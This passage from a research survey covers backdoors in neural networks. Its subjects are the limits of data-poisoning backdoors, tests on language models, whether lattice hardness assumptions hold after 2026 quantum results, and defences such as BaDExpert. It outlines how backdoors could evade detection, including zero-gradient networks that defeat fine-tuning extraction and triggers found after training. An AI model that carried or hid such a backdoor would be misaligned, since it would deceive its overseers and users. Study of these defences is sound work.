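Most attacks in the experiments described earlier planted backdoors by poisoning training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on how well this method can hide a backdoor. If the backdoor's trigger rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, the training procedure is a way to learn the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples, both triggered and clean, can run the same procedure to reconstruct the rule, and an attacker cannot plant a rule this way if it is too hard to learn.

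Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, attack success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the rule was based on a hard lattice problem, both stayed at chance.

The defender in the theorem does not have those labelled triggered examples. The theorem also excludes attackers who edit weights, tamper with randomness or optimise the poisoned inputs against a secret key.

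### Are the cryptographic assumptions still sound?

*An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI posted proofs in October 2026 that the exponential time hypothesis is false, and that a simpler refutation had followed by late November. The hypothesis said that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, requires exponential time. The refutation does not undermine the backdoor theorems, because they need only the weaker assumption that there are problems polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve.

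In November, Anthropic published an AI-discovered quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows only slightly faster than polynomial time. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) concludes that two widely used structured problems, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the speed-up exploits algebraic structure that generic lattices lack.

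Goldwasser and colleagues assume hardness for generic lattices, so their proof still stands. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured systems and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for them. An attacker who built a signature backdoor from structured lattices to save space would have less protection against a future quantum computer.

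### Extraction from ordinary networks

Neural networks can compute any Boolean circuit, so if the assumptions behind the circuit theorem hold, no efficient detector, whether or not it uses extraction, works against every backdoored network. But the theorem requires an attacker who hides an obfuscated program in the network, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe such constructions as far from practical. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce one, although a trained network could still be hard to understand in a looser sense.

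A simpler construction could defeat extraction by fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but whose gradient is zero for every loss function. Gradient descent changes nothing in such a network, so BaDExpert's two copies would remain identical to the suspect model. The defender would notice that clean accuracy had not fallen, but would have no expert to use. Defence by learning would still be possible, because it needs only the network's answers.

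The game also leaves out the attack that worked best against BaDExpert, in which the attacker searches for a new trigger after training. If that trigger exploits a mistake that the honest function also makes, f and f* agree on it. It is then not a backdoor under the game's definition, so a detector could win the game almost every time and still accept adversarial patterns.

Much is unknown about the function classes between learnable classes and general circuits. Christiano and colleagues ask whether polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. Such circuits are not efficiently learnable under a standard cryptographic assumption, so a defence would have to use something other than learning. They also suggest giving the defender information about how the function was made. In their circuit construction, a defender with the original key could compute the correct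 answer on x* and detect the backdoor immediately. Access to the training data and process might help in the same way with a real network.
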